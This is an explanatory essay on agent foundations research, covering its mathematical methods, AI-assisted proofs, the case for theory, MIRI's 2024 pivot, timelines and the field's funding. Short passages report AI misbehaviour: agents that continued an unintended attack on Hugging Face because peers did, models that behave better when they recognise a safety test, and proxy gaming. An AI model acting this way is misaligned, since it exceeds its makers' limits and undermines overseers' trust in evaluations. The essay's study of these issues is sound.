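Philosophers can propose a concept, say what it is for and find cases where it goes wrong, but they can't easily foresee what it implies. Few people would have guessed that an agent that searches for proofs about its own payoffs could take a five-dollar bill over a ten-dollar one, but this follows from Löb's theorem in a few lines. Mathematicians can find such consequences, but they can't prove that they chose the right concept. In the dispute over functional decision theory, both sides accept the arithmetic in the bomb and blackmail problems but disagree about what it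 means to choose rationally.

### Does the field need experiments?

People trained in other subjects often find this way of working strange. Altair tried to explain why in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, a 2025 LessWrong post. Scientists look for a theory that explains what they observe, while mathematicians can study axioms that describe nothing real. Researchers in agent foundations want to understand something real, but use almost entirely mathematical methods. Altair says that being asked which experiments he plans feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype.

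Altair gives several reasons. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks building one to study it would be fatally dangerous. He thinks present AI models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. He also doesn't think he lacks facts. Chemists needed many measurements because everyday observations are compatible with many theories of matter. With AI, people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, but haven't worked out what follows from them. Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's day, a century before electronic computers, could have discovered the theory of computation if they had needed it badly enough. Theorists also learned much about quantum computers before anyone built one.

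A commenter on the post who doesn't work on AI safety objects first that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the rest. Einstein said he would have trusted general relativity even if the eclipse measurements had gone against it, but that story is famous partly because it is unusual. Most elegant theories don't fit the world, and only observation can identify the ones that do.

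The critic also argues that theories of agency can be tested. Humans are at least partly agents, and anyone can cheaply run experiments on current AI models. If a theory applies to neither, why would it apply to the first powerful AI? Nate Soares, whom the critic quotes, expects the first powerful AI to be a tangle of makeshift parts with no separate goal inside. Researchers also lack at least one important fact, which is how far such systems behave like agents.

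Finally, the critic doubts the comparison with computation, because computation may be unusually easy to formalise. Even with computation, people needed experience to learn when the theory was useful. For example, the theory classes a program that takes 10³⁰ × n steps on an input of length n as efficient, because its running time grows only in proportion to n. But a computer that performed a billion billion steps per second would need more than 30,000 years to run it on an input of length 1.

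Another commenter answered that many basic concepts came from thinking of this kind, including Turing's machines and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity. A further example is Leo Szilard's work on *Maxwell's demon*, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to create useful energy without doing any work. Szilard argued that the demon must use up useful energy to get the information it needs. The commenter added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. The critic replied that the ideas from physics survived because scientists later tested them.

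Altair then clarified that his work does need contact with reality. When he formulates a conjecture, he constantly worries about whether its assumptions match the real world. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems, but after a little over three years he had none strong enough to test.

### Which premises survive

Altair's claim about confusion holds up well. Turing could not have learned from any measurement what "mechanical procedure" ought to mean, and no measurement will settle whether a person's liver is an optimiser. The critic's point about forgotten theories shows that most attempts fail, but the critic doesn't offer another way to find a definition.

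His claim that there is nothing useful to test is much weaker. A definition of agency that covers dogs and people should have consequences for both. Experiments can also show what happens where a theorem's assumptions fail, as Richens and colleagues' tests on imperfect agents did. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had used ideas close to agent foundations to predict that language models, without extra training, would be fairly good at predicting sequences drawn from a prior like AIXI's. They apparently are, though the participant calls the evidence very loose.

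Altair also believes that decades of living among people have given him enough information about agents. This is doubtful. People had watched objects move for thousands of years before Galileo, and many still believed that heavy things fall faster because they are heavy.

The comparison with Turing helps Altair less than he suggested. He wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers, but two commenters doubted this, and Altair agreed that he wasn't very confident of it. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* supports the commenters, describing Turing as setting out to answer the question about decidability that Gödel's work had left open. The difference matters because Turing inherited a precise question and could tell when he had answered it, while the agent structure problem still has no precise statement.

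Nobody knows yet whether agency is as easy to formalise as computation. One commenter suggested that agents might be more like the complex systems that biologists study. Under Kleiber's law, for example, an animal's energy use rises roughly as the three-quarters power of its mass, so an animal 16 times heavier uses about eight times as much energy. Biologists found this by measuring animals, and Geoffrey West and his colleagues later derived it from the shape of the networks that carry resources around the body. If agents follow laws like this one, mathematicians will need observations to know what to explain.

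### A field without a paradigm

Researchers often call agent foundations *preparadigmatic*, meaning that people in the field don't yet share basic concepts, methods or standards of success. The term comes from the work of the historian Thomas Kuhn, whose example in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) was the study of light before Newton. Some writers held that light consisted of particles coming from objects, others that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others that something came out of the eye. Each school emphasised the phenomena that its own theory explained best and left the rest for later. Since writers couldn't assume any common ground, each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and chose freely which observations to discuss. Newton gave the subject its first widely accepted paradigm, which later writers could use as a starting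 point.

Ruthenis notes in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* that agent foundations researchers still disagree about whether to define agency through ideal utility maximisers or through internal structure, and about whether goal-directed behaviour is the right thing to study. Calling the field "preparadigmatic" suggests that a paradigm will come, but it may not. A commenter on Altair's agenda argued that intelligent systems are too complex for one theory to describe completely. On this view, many theories will each be partly right, and sharp distinctions between kinds of optimiser will work only for very simple systems.

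### How to recognise progress

Another reader of the agenda asked how anyone would know whether the field was making real progress. One answer was that new ideas need time. Einstein was puzzled by light at 16 but had nothing to publish about it until about ten years later. Pressure for quick results might push researchers towards questions that are easy to score. That warning is fair, but people on the wrong track can also be patient and sure of themselves, so the field needs some outward signs of progress.

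Impossibility results are among the most useful in this work because they hold however clever the designer is. Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to give up an assumption. Thornley, for example, responded to his theorems about shutdown by dropping the assumption of complete preferences, which led to a new design. An impossibility result can still be irrelevant if no real system meets its assumptions.

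Church reached a definition of computability equivalent to Turing's without starting from machines, which was strong evidence for Turing's definition. Such independent agreement is harder to find in agent foundations, where many researchers read the same forum and influence one another. The best candidate is the idea that a successful agent must contain a model of its surroundings. Ashby and Conant reached it in 1970, Wonham reached something similar in control engineering, and Richens and colleagues reached it through machine learning. But their theorems use different notions of a model, so they agree much less exactly than Turing's and Church's definitions do.

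A definition also gains support when it works for examples that its author didn't have in mind. Ruthenis illustrates failure with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought was released by burning. Many materials get lighter when they burn, which fits the theory, but metals get heavier, so in metals phlogiston had to have negative mass. Chemists usually invented such explanations after they had seen the result. A theory of agents would have a similar problem if its supporters had to add a new clause for each counterexample, such as the bottle cap.

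An answer is more impressive when somebody posed the question beforehand, since nobody can then adjust the question to fit the answer. "Logical Induction" does well by this standard, because it compares its algorithm with a list of properties that people had wanted for years. The number of theorems is a poor measure of progress, because people can prove something about almost any exact definition.

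### What AI tools contribute

If AI systems could do this kind of work, progress might no longer depend on so few people. In the 2026 forum thread *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?*, a researcher who works with David Lorell reported that Lorell tries to hand a task to a language model about once a day. The researcher said the models are most useful as a better search engine, for finding facts that somebody has already established. Occasionally a model can combine a few known facts into a proof that is technically dense but conceptually simple. Models have also made the pair's programming much faster, including simple tests of their ideas. For anything new, the researcher called them "almost always useless", because they string together words that sound relevant but make no sense. Asked later about Fable and Sol, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the researcher said they were better at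 what earlier models could already do, but it was too soon to judge them on new theory.

This is one small team's experience, and models have kept improving. In August 2026, Lorell himself used language models to prove the conjecture about stochastic and deterministic natural latents. But he and Wentworth had stated that conjecture more than a year earlier, and inventing natural latents was a different kind of task from proving a stated conjecture.

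OpenAI showed how good models have become at answering stated questions when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and an unreleased model wrote most of the material. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and each published result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. These numbers don't give a success rate, because OpenAI selected what to publish and did not release the problems its model failed to solve.

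Much of this work still needs checking. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean that a computer can check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but expects errors among the rest, some of them perhaps serious.

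A proof that passes in Lean may differ from the written proof that people read. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found they contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem.

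*Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) describes a declaration by more than 20 Fields Medal winners, who have a more basic worry. They fear a flood of solutions that add nothing to human understanding. Such solutions would be a particular problem in agent foundations, where people want proofs mainly for the understanding they give. Lorell's proof about natural latents already has this drawback.

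The release also leaves it unclear whether models can choose good questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians found some of the problems so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they suspected the model had posed them itself, rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, models can already pose problems as well as answer them. But a new problem in established mathematics is still easier to judge than a new concept, because mathematicians already agree on what terms like "prime number" mean, while "agent" has no agreed definition.

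The main difficulty in agent foundations is finding good definitions, and a computer-checked proof can leave that unsolved. Suppose a researcher defines an agent as anything that maximises some utility function, and asks a model to prove that every rock is an agent. The proof is short and would pass Lean's checker. Someone still has to notice that the definition is useless and think of a better one. Fast provers would help with this, because a researcher could propose a definition and learn the same day that it covers rocks. She would learn most from a proof she could read, since she could see which part of the definition makes rocks count as agents.

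## Whether the theory can be useful in time

Good definitions reduce the risk from AI only if they reach the people who build AI systems before those systems become dangerous. *How theory can help AI safety* acknowledges that the connection between theory and practice is hard to explain to outsiders. It is hard to see, for instance, how a paper on category theory would change the code that programmers at OpenAI write. Researchers in the field mostly expect theory to influence practice indirectly. Exact definitions could help evaluators find hidden goals in trained networks and let engineers aim for corrigibility itself instead of behaviour that looks corrigible to a tester.

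The case for doing this work first runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe will pursue goals, so they will be agents.
2. Safety methods that work on weaker systems may fail on these.
3. People may not get a second chance after the first serious failure.
4. So people need to understand agents before they build powerful ones.

### Proxies and exact definitions

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), Wentworth bases his version of the case on *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops tracking what people want once someone tries hard to maximise it. In one story, planners rewarded a Soviet nail factory for the number of nails it made and got vast numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded weight instead, they got heavy lumps of steel. An AI trained on people's judgements of good and bad would likewise learn to produce whatever looks good to them.

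Wentworth thinks a sufficiently exact definition can avoid this problem. His example is a piece of secure equipment that leaks a radio signal. The designers might require zero correlation between the leak and the signals inside, but correlation is only a proxy for secrecy. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is its square. The correlation is exactly zero, yet an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the internal signal is 0. On average, the leak reveals about 0.92 of the signal's 1.58 bits. If the designers instead require zero *mutual information*, observing the leak doesn't change the probability of any internal signal, so no eavesdropper can learn anything about the signal from it. Wentworth calls a definition this robust a concept's "True Name". The guarantee covers only the radio leak, so a spy could still get the information in other ways, such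 as by bribing an engineer.

Yudkowsky made a related case in a 2018 dialogue set in a world where engineers build rockets but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. One character wants to point a rocket at the Moon and steer. The other is trying to work out how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles an airless Earth forever. She doesn't expect anyone to travel by cannon, but she is alarmed that nobody can solve the problem, because people who could plot a course to the Moon would find it easy. Yudkowsky meant this as an answer to people who ask which accident the work on tiling agents would prevent.

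The analogy explains the motive better than it supports the conclusion. We know the question about the cannonball was a good one because Newton's physics turned out to be right, and Yudkowsky's character admits that it is hard to tell in advance which questions matter.

### How well the premises hold up

*Agents are dangerous* gives a reason to worry about agents in particular. A system that can search for ways to reach a goal can apply that search to anything its model of the world covers, including ways to gain more power. According to the page, it is very unclear how far this holds for systems that are only approximately agents.

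Recent events support part of this. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack and carried on. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". So trained systems can pursue a task past the limits their makers intended. But an agent that goes along with its peers differs considerably from the ideal maximiser in the theorems. Großmann also argues that individually aligned AI systems can do harm together, for example through competition, and a theory of single agents could miss this.

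Experiments provide good evidence that tests can mislead. Großmann describes one by Gao and colleagues, who optimised a model against a proxy for what people wanted. With more optimisation, the model's score on a better measure rose and then fell, as Goodhart's law predicts. In another experiment, researchers trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model can score well partly because it recognises the test. Both findings support the premise, but they came from existing models, so at least some of these failures appear early enough to study.

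The claim that there may be only one chance is the hardest to assess. People survived the attack on Hugging Face and investigated it, so not every failure is the last. But Wentworth worries about failures that look like success until the system is too powerful to correct. The most important disagreement between the field and its critics is probably over whether milder failures of this kind will come first, and whether anyone will notice them.

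Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. Wentworth concedes that people might stumble on a method that works. Markets gave us good nails, through competition and reputation, long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets, and people could see that one-time pads (codes that use a random key only once) were secure before anyone could prove it. But he adds that people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often disastrously, because it is hard to tell which parts of a method are essential.

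*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is more sceptical about theory. It argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, intuition and crude tricks, and expects alignment to go the same way. This record is weaker evidence about alignment than it seems. Programmers can see whether a trick made a model more capable, but a trick that only makes a model appear safe can produce the same test results as one that makes it safe. Still, this is an argument for trying to understand AI in general, which experimenters who study the insides of networks also do.

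### MIRI's verdict

In 2024, MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It would continue some research but now prioritize policy and communication, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

One reason was that MIRI thought the field, including MIRI itself, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most researchers were avoiding the central difficulties. Another was time. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people across most tasks) would arrive in nine years. A ten-year programme that started in 2024 would have finished about two years after that date. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of the staff more than they expected.

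The third reason was that politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI predicted. MIRI thought its policy work was also "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of. Because MIRI was choosing between plans that it thought would probably fail, someone better at proofs than at politics could accept its reasoning and still choose to work on proofs. One MIRI researcher dissented on similar grounds, arguing that research was what MIRI did best and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators develop safety standards.

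MIRI's 2024 forecast covered alignment research as a whole, but its direct experience was mostly of its own projects. Much of the broader field, including infra-Bayesianism and the theorems about natural latents, is younger than those projects. The reply people sometimes make, that the verdict concerned only MIRI's own programme, is therefore half right. MIRI's 2020 statement that a research push had "largely failed" was narrower, and referred to the newer, engineering-heavy work it began in 2017. Research has continued since the 2024 verdict. LessWrong's list of posts includes a small result about tiling from May 2025 and a post from that December on finding agents in data without being told where they are.

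Few people have worked on these questions, so the lack of a complete theory is only weak evidence that there is none to find. It is stronger evidence that nobody will complete one soon. More researchers could try more ideas at once, but they couldn't speed up the work much where each idea depends on the one before it.

### Ideal agents and trained networks

AIXI and FairBot look nothing like the networks that companies train. Critics complain that a theory which applies equally to every design ignores what we know about the current one, which learns first from human writing and then from rewards. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects training to favour rules of thumb over searching through possible plans, because searching takes much more computation. If he is right, evaluators who look inside a network for a goal and a search process may find neither.

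Defenders point out that recent models do search, by trying many lines of reasoning before they answer. Shah replies that thinking for longer is quite different from having a goal stored in one place, where someone could find it and change it. A general theory also has the advantage of not depending on a guess about how future AI will be designed. Yudkowsky once expected little from neural networks, and a theory built around his guess would now be useless.

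The lack of predictions is a more serious problem. Altair had none strong enough to test. Defenders of MIRI answer that trained systems now show several behaviours it warned about, such as deception and the exploitation of flawed proxies. This supports MIRI's general outlook, but the warnings came from informal arguments, not from theorems about logical uncertainty or self-trust.

### Does everyone else choose easy problems?

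Slow theory would matter less if other safety researchers were solving the central problems by experiment, but Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that they aren't. He compares them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He describes one newcomer who spends a few months trying to get a model to reveal what it knows, rightly sees that she has made no progress, and leaves for policy work. Another studies debates between AIs, gets modest results, and keeps his funding.

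Suppose 50 people start on an easy problem and 50 on a hard one. Each year, 60% of those on the easy problem and 10% of those on the hard one have results to show, and funders renew only those people's grants. After two years, 18 people still work on the easy problem and an average of 0.5 work on the hard one. This can happen even if everyone is hardworking and honest. Wentworth adds that many people flinch from hard problems when they see no way to start. He wants to recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist.

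A reviewer of the essay objected that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because people should put more effort into problems they can solve. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about newcomers' technical background. Wentworth assumes that the popular problems are unimportant and refers readers to other posts, so his model explains a failure that he hasn't shown in the essay.

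The model also applies to agent foundations. Mathematicians can choose questions because they lead to proofs, and Soares and Fallenstein deliberately picked problems that people could start on immediately.

### Results that help before a theory is complete

Impossibility results can be useful early, as Thornley's theorems about shutdown were. Großmann collects others. In 2026, Agarwal proved that a finite number of observations can't generally certify that a system has a given alignment property when the possible inputs are unlimited. Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

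A regulator who knows these results can reject a company's claim that passing 10,000 tests proves its model safe in every situation, and ask for limits on what the model may do. But Großmann stresses that the results describe the worst case, so a particular system may be much easier to check. Most of them also come from general computer science, so they support theoretical work in general more than agent foundations in particular.

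### How much time is left

Recent measurements of AI progress have made short timelines more plausible. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. By May, METR considered its tasks too short to measure the strongest models reliably. These tasks have answers that someone can check, so the trend doesn't show when a model could invent a good definition of agency.

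Forecasts still differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI in October 2032. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median expert estimate of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform at least nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest its experts are underestimating progress.

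Governments or companies could also give researchers more time by slowing AI progress. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The Associated Press reported later that month that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. A short slowdown wouldn't be enough for slow research anyway. Halving the pace of AI progress would turn three years into six, which is still too little for a ten-year programme. MIRI wants a much longer halt, although Yudkowsky and Soares would use it to make people more intelligent first and then leave alignment to those people.

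### A ten-year programme with three years or twenty

Unfinished theory might still be useful if AI systems can finish it. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that future AI systems doing research will need directions, and that people can give better ones for a subject they have already partly clarified. On this view, a partial decision theory is better than none, even if people alone would need decades to complete it.

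Readers objected that the AI would have to be trustworthy enough to do alignment research, which is part of what the research is meant to ensure, and that someone would have to choose to spend computing power on that research. Nikola Jurkovic concluded that theorists should work on their credibility with the leading companies. Wentworth replied that outsiders could use the models those companies sell, but others expected the companies to keep the best models, or most of the computing power, for themselves. Another reader, Charbel-Raphaël, thought that short timelines reduce the value of long-term research by a factor of about ten. He also warned that a flawed theory could send the AI in the wrong direction.

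Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and how much good a strategy would do in it. Suppose a ten-year programme would reduce risk by 10 units if people had time to finish it, after allowing for the chance that it fails, and a two-year project would reduce risk by 3 units. These numbers are invented, apart from the factor of ten, which is Charbel-Raphaël's guess.

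| | Three years left | Twenty years left |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year programme, if only finished work counts | 0 | 10 |
| Ten-year programme, if AI can continue it | 1 | 10 |
| Two-year project | 3 | 3 |

If only finished work counts, the long programme is the better choice when the probability of having twenty years is above 30%. If AI can continue the work, the threshold falls to about 22%. So even someone who thinks three years is more likely than twenty could reasonably choose the long programme.

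The answer changes if work matters more when time is short. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* argues that it does, because short timelines are riskier and a future that resembles the present is easier to plan for. The commenter gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. If the two-year project were worth 6 units instead of 3 when three years remain, the threshold would rise to about 42%.

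The horizon also affects how theorists should spend their time. With three years left, they would do best to state their open problems precisely, record which approaches failed and why, and learn to supervise AI systems that do research. With eleven, they might complete the theory in ten and leave engineers only a year to use it. With twenty, they could abandon a bad definition after five years, start again, and still leave engineers five years.

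## Who does the work and who pays for it

Nobody publishes a count of the people who work on agent foundations. The closest source is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which divides a year's research into about 70 agendas and estimates the number of full-time workers on many of them.

### Counting the researchers

Several of the review's entries cover agent foundations, broadly defined. The last row of the table, included for comparison, covers attempts to reverse-engineer trained networks.

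| Entry | Works listed | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | no estimate |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 |
| Tiling agents | 4 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 10 | 1–10 |
| Theory of how powerful agents behave, including Thornley's work on shutdown | 10 | 1–10 |
| Other work on corrigibility | 9 | 1–10 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 33 | 100–200 |

Leaving out reverse engineering, the estimates add up to between 7 and 43 people. That total includes nobody for agent foundations itself, and it counts some people twice. Abram Demski, the only person named under tiling, is also listed under agent foundations. Wentworth and Lorell are listed under both natural abstractions and the theory of how agents behave.

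Counting names avoids this problem, and the first six entries name 20 different people. But the lists are incomplete, since Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote four of the works listed under agent foundations but isn't among the eight people named there.

Arb Research, which produced the review, looked at work published between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025. Its team collected more than 3,000 links from preprint archives, forums, newsletters and a year of Twitter. Language models sorted the links first, then people went through the results by hand, and the review includes about 800 of them. The team spent only about two hours on each entry and says it lacks special expertise in almost all of them, but it asked 50 safety researchers to check the parts they knew best. The team doesn't explain how it estimated the headcounts.

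The team also admits that it mostly finds work that someone can already write a paper about, and it left out private documents and chat servers. These gaps matter more for agent foundations than for most subjects, because a researcher who spends three years on a definition may publish nothing in the year of the survey. The survey does name some students and part-time fellows.

An estimated 20 to 50 people spend most of their working time on agent foundations, broadly defined. The lower number is a count of names, and the upper one allows for people the survey missed. The true number could lie outside this range because it depends heavily on who is included. It would be much smaller if we included only people working on MIRI's original questions, and larger if we included every philosopher who writes about Newcomb's problem. Reverse engineering alone probably has two to ten times as many people.

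### Two closures in 2024

MIRI had paid people to work on these questions for about a decade. When it decided to put policy and communication first, its leaders considered giving the agent foundations team a new focus or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own funding. They chose to part ways instead, and the team left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. Demski then asked publicly for funding.

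Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) as a shared organisation for the former MIRI researchers. It applied on behalf of several of them to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder of AI safety. It received relatively little, and the researchers continued to look for money separately.

Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute had closed two months earlier, on 16 April 2024. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and its researchers included Stuart Armstrong, who devised utility indifference. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* (2024) quotes the institute's own account of the closure. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

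MIRI's leaders stopped supporting the research because they no longer had enough hope in it. The Oxford institute had attracted money from Elon Musk, the European Research Council and others, but it depended on a faculty that no longer wanted it. In both cases, researchers lost an employer that could pay them for years at a time. Most programmes that now bring people into the field pay them for ten weeks to a year.

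### Small research groups

Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood lead Dovetail, which tries to prove theorems about agents and their structure. Before Dovetail had its current funding, Altair advertised in *Work with me on agent foundations* for one person to join him for three months. He offered $25 an hour for 20 hours a week, or about $6,500 in total. The money came from a grant by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers. Dovetail received 14 applications for its first fellowship. Altair accepted three people, and a fourth came from an earlier project of his. Some applicants weren't a good match for the research, but the general standard impressed him, and he wished he had more money to give out.

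The money came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Dovetail (2025) planned to use the grant to add four to six people alongside its two leaders. They would work remotely, since Dovetail has no office, at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year, so a ten-week fellowship pays about £6,900. Some fellows stay for a year. The group expects newcomers to need about six weeks to learn enough to see how the ideas relate to its research problems. Dovetail was recruiting again in April 2026, when the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) carried its advertisement. This time, only people based in the UK could apply, according to the listing *Research Fellowship (2026)*.

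Vanessa Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), works on the learning-theoretic agenda, including infra-Bayesianism. Its members are Kosoy and Alexander Appel, one person fewer than the review's estimate for the agenda. In an undated funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy reports that they had spent about 400,000 dollars in the past year. She sought money to hire a third researcher for about a year through Manifund, a website where people can fund projects directly, but raised nothing. Kosoy is also a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, and her thesis research is the same as her work for CORAL.

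Wentworth and Lorell still work together on natural latents. The review names no funder for natural abstractions, tiling or agent foundations, so it is hard to say what their work costs.

### Programmes that bring people in

PIBBSS is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), but it has kept the old name for its fellowship, which brings researchers from subjects such as neuroscience, ecology and philosophy into AI safety for about three months. PIBBSS (2026) reports more than 73 alumni since 2022. The summer 2026 fellowship took place in London, and the next will run in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, with about 20 fellows. Each will receive $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight.

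Only some of the research PIBBSS supports is agent foundations. Martín Soto worked on logical updatelessness as a fellow, but other fellows have studied how language models represent information, or how the law could make AI companies pay for harm. Nora Ammann, who co-founded the organisation, wrote in a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS* that she wasn't entirely happy with its research from the first two years. She had seen many interesting theories come to nothing because nobody turned them into something testable. She therefore supported giving 10% to 15% of the places to people doing experiments with machine learning.

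Iliad organises conferences and courses on the mathematics of AI alignment. It first ran a research residency with PIBBSS and has since developed that into two programmes in London, described in Iliad's *Announcing* (2026). One is a month-long course, scheduled for April, June and August 2026, that covers agent foundations among many other topics. The other is a three-month fellowship, run with PrincInt, in which each fellow does research with a mentor. Iliad wants people who could do a doctorate in mathematics, physics or computer science, but it doesn't require one.

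AFFINE has also started teaching. Its *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* advertised a seminar in Hostačov, near Prague, from 28 April to 28 May 2026, with free food and accommodation. *AFFINE a retrospective* reports that 30 people took part. Demski, Kosoy and others taught them. Some participants wanted to work in governance or public communication rather than theory.

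The organisers plan a second seminar for January 2027 and hope to start a longer fellowship. In Manifund's *AFFINE Event-Prep*, they asked for enough to pay three people the minimum wage for two months of preparation. Manifund lists one donation of $10,000 to the project.

### Universities, companies and a large newcomer

Some of the work described earlier comes from people with ordinary research jobs. Richens and Everitt work at Google DeepMind, whose safety teams include a Causal Incentives Working Group. At Carnegie Mellon, Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld study how AI systems could cooperate when they can predict or read one another. The review estimates that about ten people work full-time on theory of this kind. Most of them probably wouldn't call their subject agent foundations, which is one reason the size of the field is so uncertain.

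The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a theoretical programme, an attempt to prove that safety methods would work with enough data and computing power. According to the review, 5 to 10 people work on it full-time. In June 2026, researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how networks develop during training, founded a non-profit called Resolution. Its founding team includes AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who gave up a tenured post to work on alignment. By the time of Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and had nearly 30 staff.

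Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time workers within two years, which would make it about as large as the whole field of agent foundations. Its founders think theoretical work is valuable, partly because a proof can show which direction of automated research is worth following. But they come mainly from work on debate between AIs and on the mathematics of learning in neural networks, so a lot of its work will be on questions outside agent foundations.

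### Where researchers meet

For people who mostly work alone or in pairs, a conference may be the only chance to see the rest of the field. Iliad planned about 35 places for Agent Foundations 2026, the third conference in the series, held at Carnegie Mellon from 2 to 6 March. The number of places is a useful but weak check on the estimate that the field has 20 to 50 people, because some of them would have stayed at home and some visitors would have come from neighbouring subjects.

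The larger ILIAD conference was due to run in Berkeley from 3 to 7 August. Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people, offered free tickets, and helped some participants with travel and accommodation. Participants could propose and lead their own sessions. The planned attendance was several times the size of the agent foundations field because the conference also covered debate, the supervision of stronger AIs and the theory of how networks learn.

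Iliad published both sets of numbers when it invited applications, so actual attendance may have been higher or lower. The figure of 30 people at AFFINE's seminar is a count made after the event.

### Grants and their sizes

ARIA's grants are the best documented. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* describes 15 small projects, including Dovetail, with budgets of up to £500,000 each. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) lists a minimum budget of £10,000 and a maximum length of two years. ARIA originally intended to support about ten projects and expected most to cost less than the maximum, according to its *‘Mathematics for Safe AI’ funding call*. Several of the funded projects are about checking software or hardware and have little to do with what an agent is.

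At Dovetail's rate of pay, the maximum of £500,000 would cover nearly 14 years of full-time work, before any other costs. ARIA doesn't say how much of it Dovetail received.

The other known sums vary enormously:

| Recipient | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Altair's fellow | about $6,500 | three months, part-time |
| AFFINE | $10,000 | preparing a seminar |
| PIBBSS | $25,000 | one donor's contribution |
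| Kosoy's group | about $400,000 | a year's spending, from five funders |
| Resolution | $108 million, and up to $52 million more | a new organisation |

Dovetail pays about 50,000 dollars for a full-time year, and Kosoy's group spends about 200,000 dollars per researcher, including all its other costs. If the whole field has 20 to 50 people and each costs an amount in that range, the total is very roughly 1 million to 10 million dollars a year.

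Much of this money seems to come from a few funders. The Long-Term Future Fund and ARIA have each supported both Altair and Kosoy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported Kosoy's group and former MIRI researchers. The other funders on Kosoy's list are MIRI and a donor lottery, in which one winner decides where everyone's money goes. Some of the people who run these organisations have also worked together. Ammann, for example, left the leadership of PIBBSS to work on an ARIA programme with David Dalrymple, who also directs the agency's work on mathematics for safe AI.

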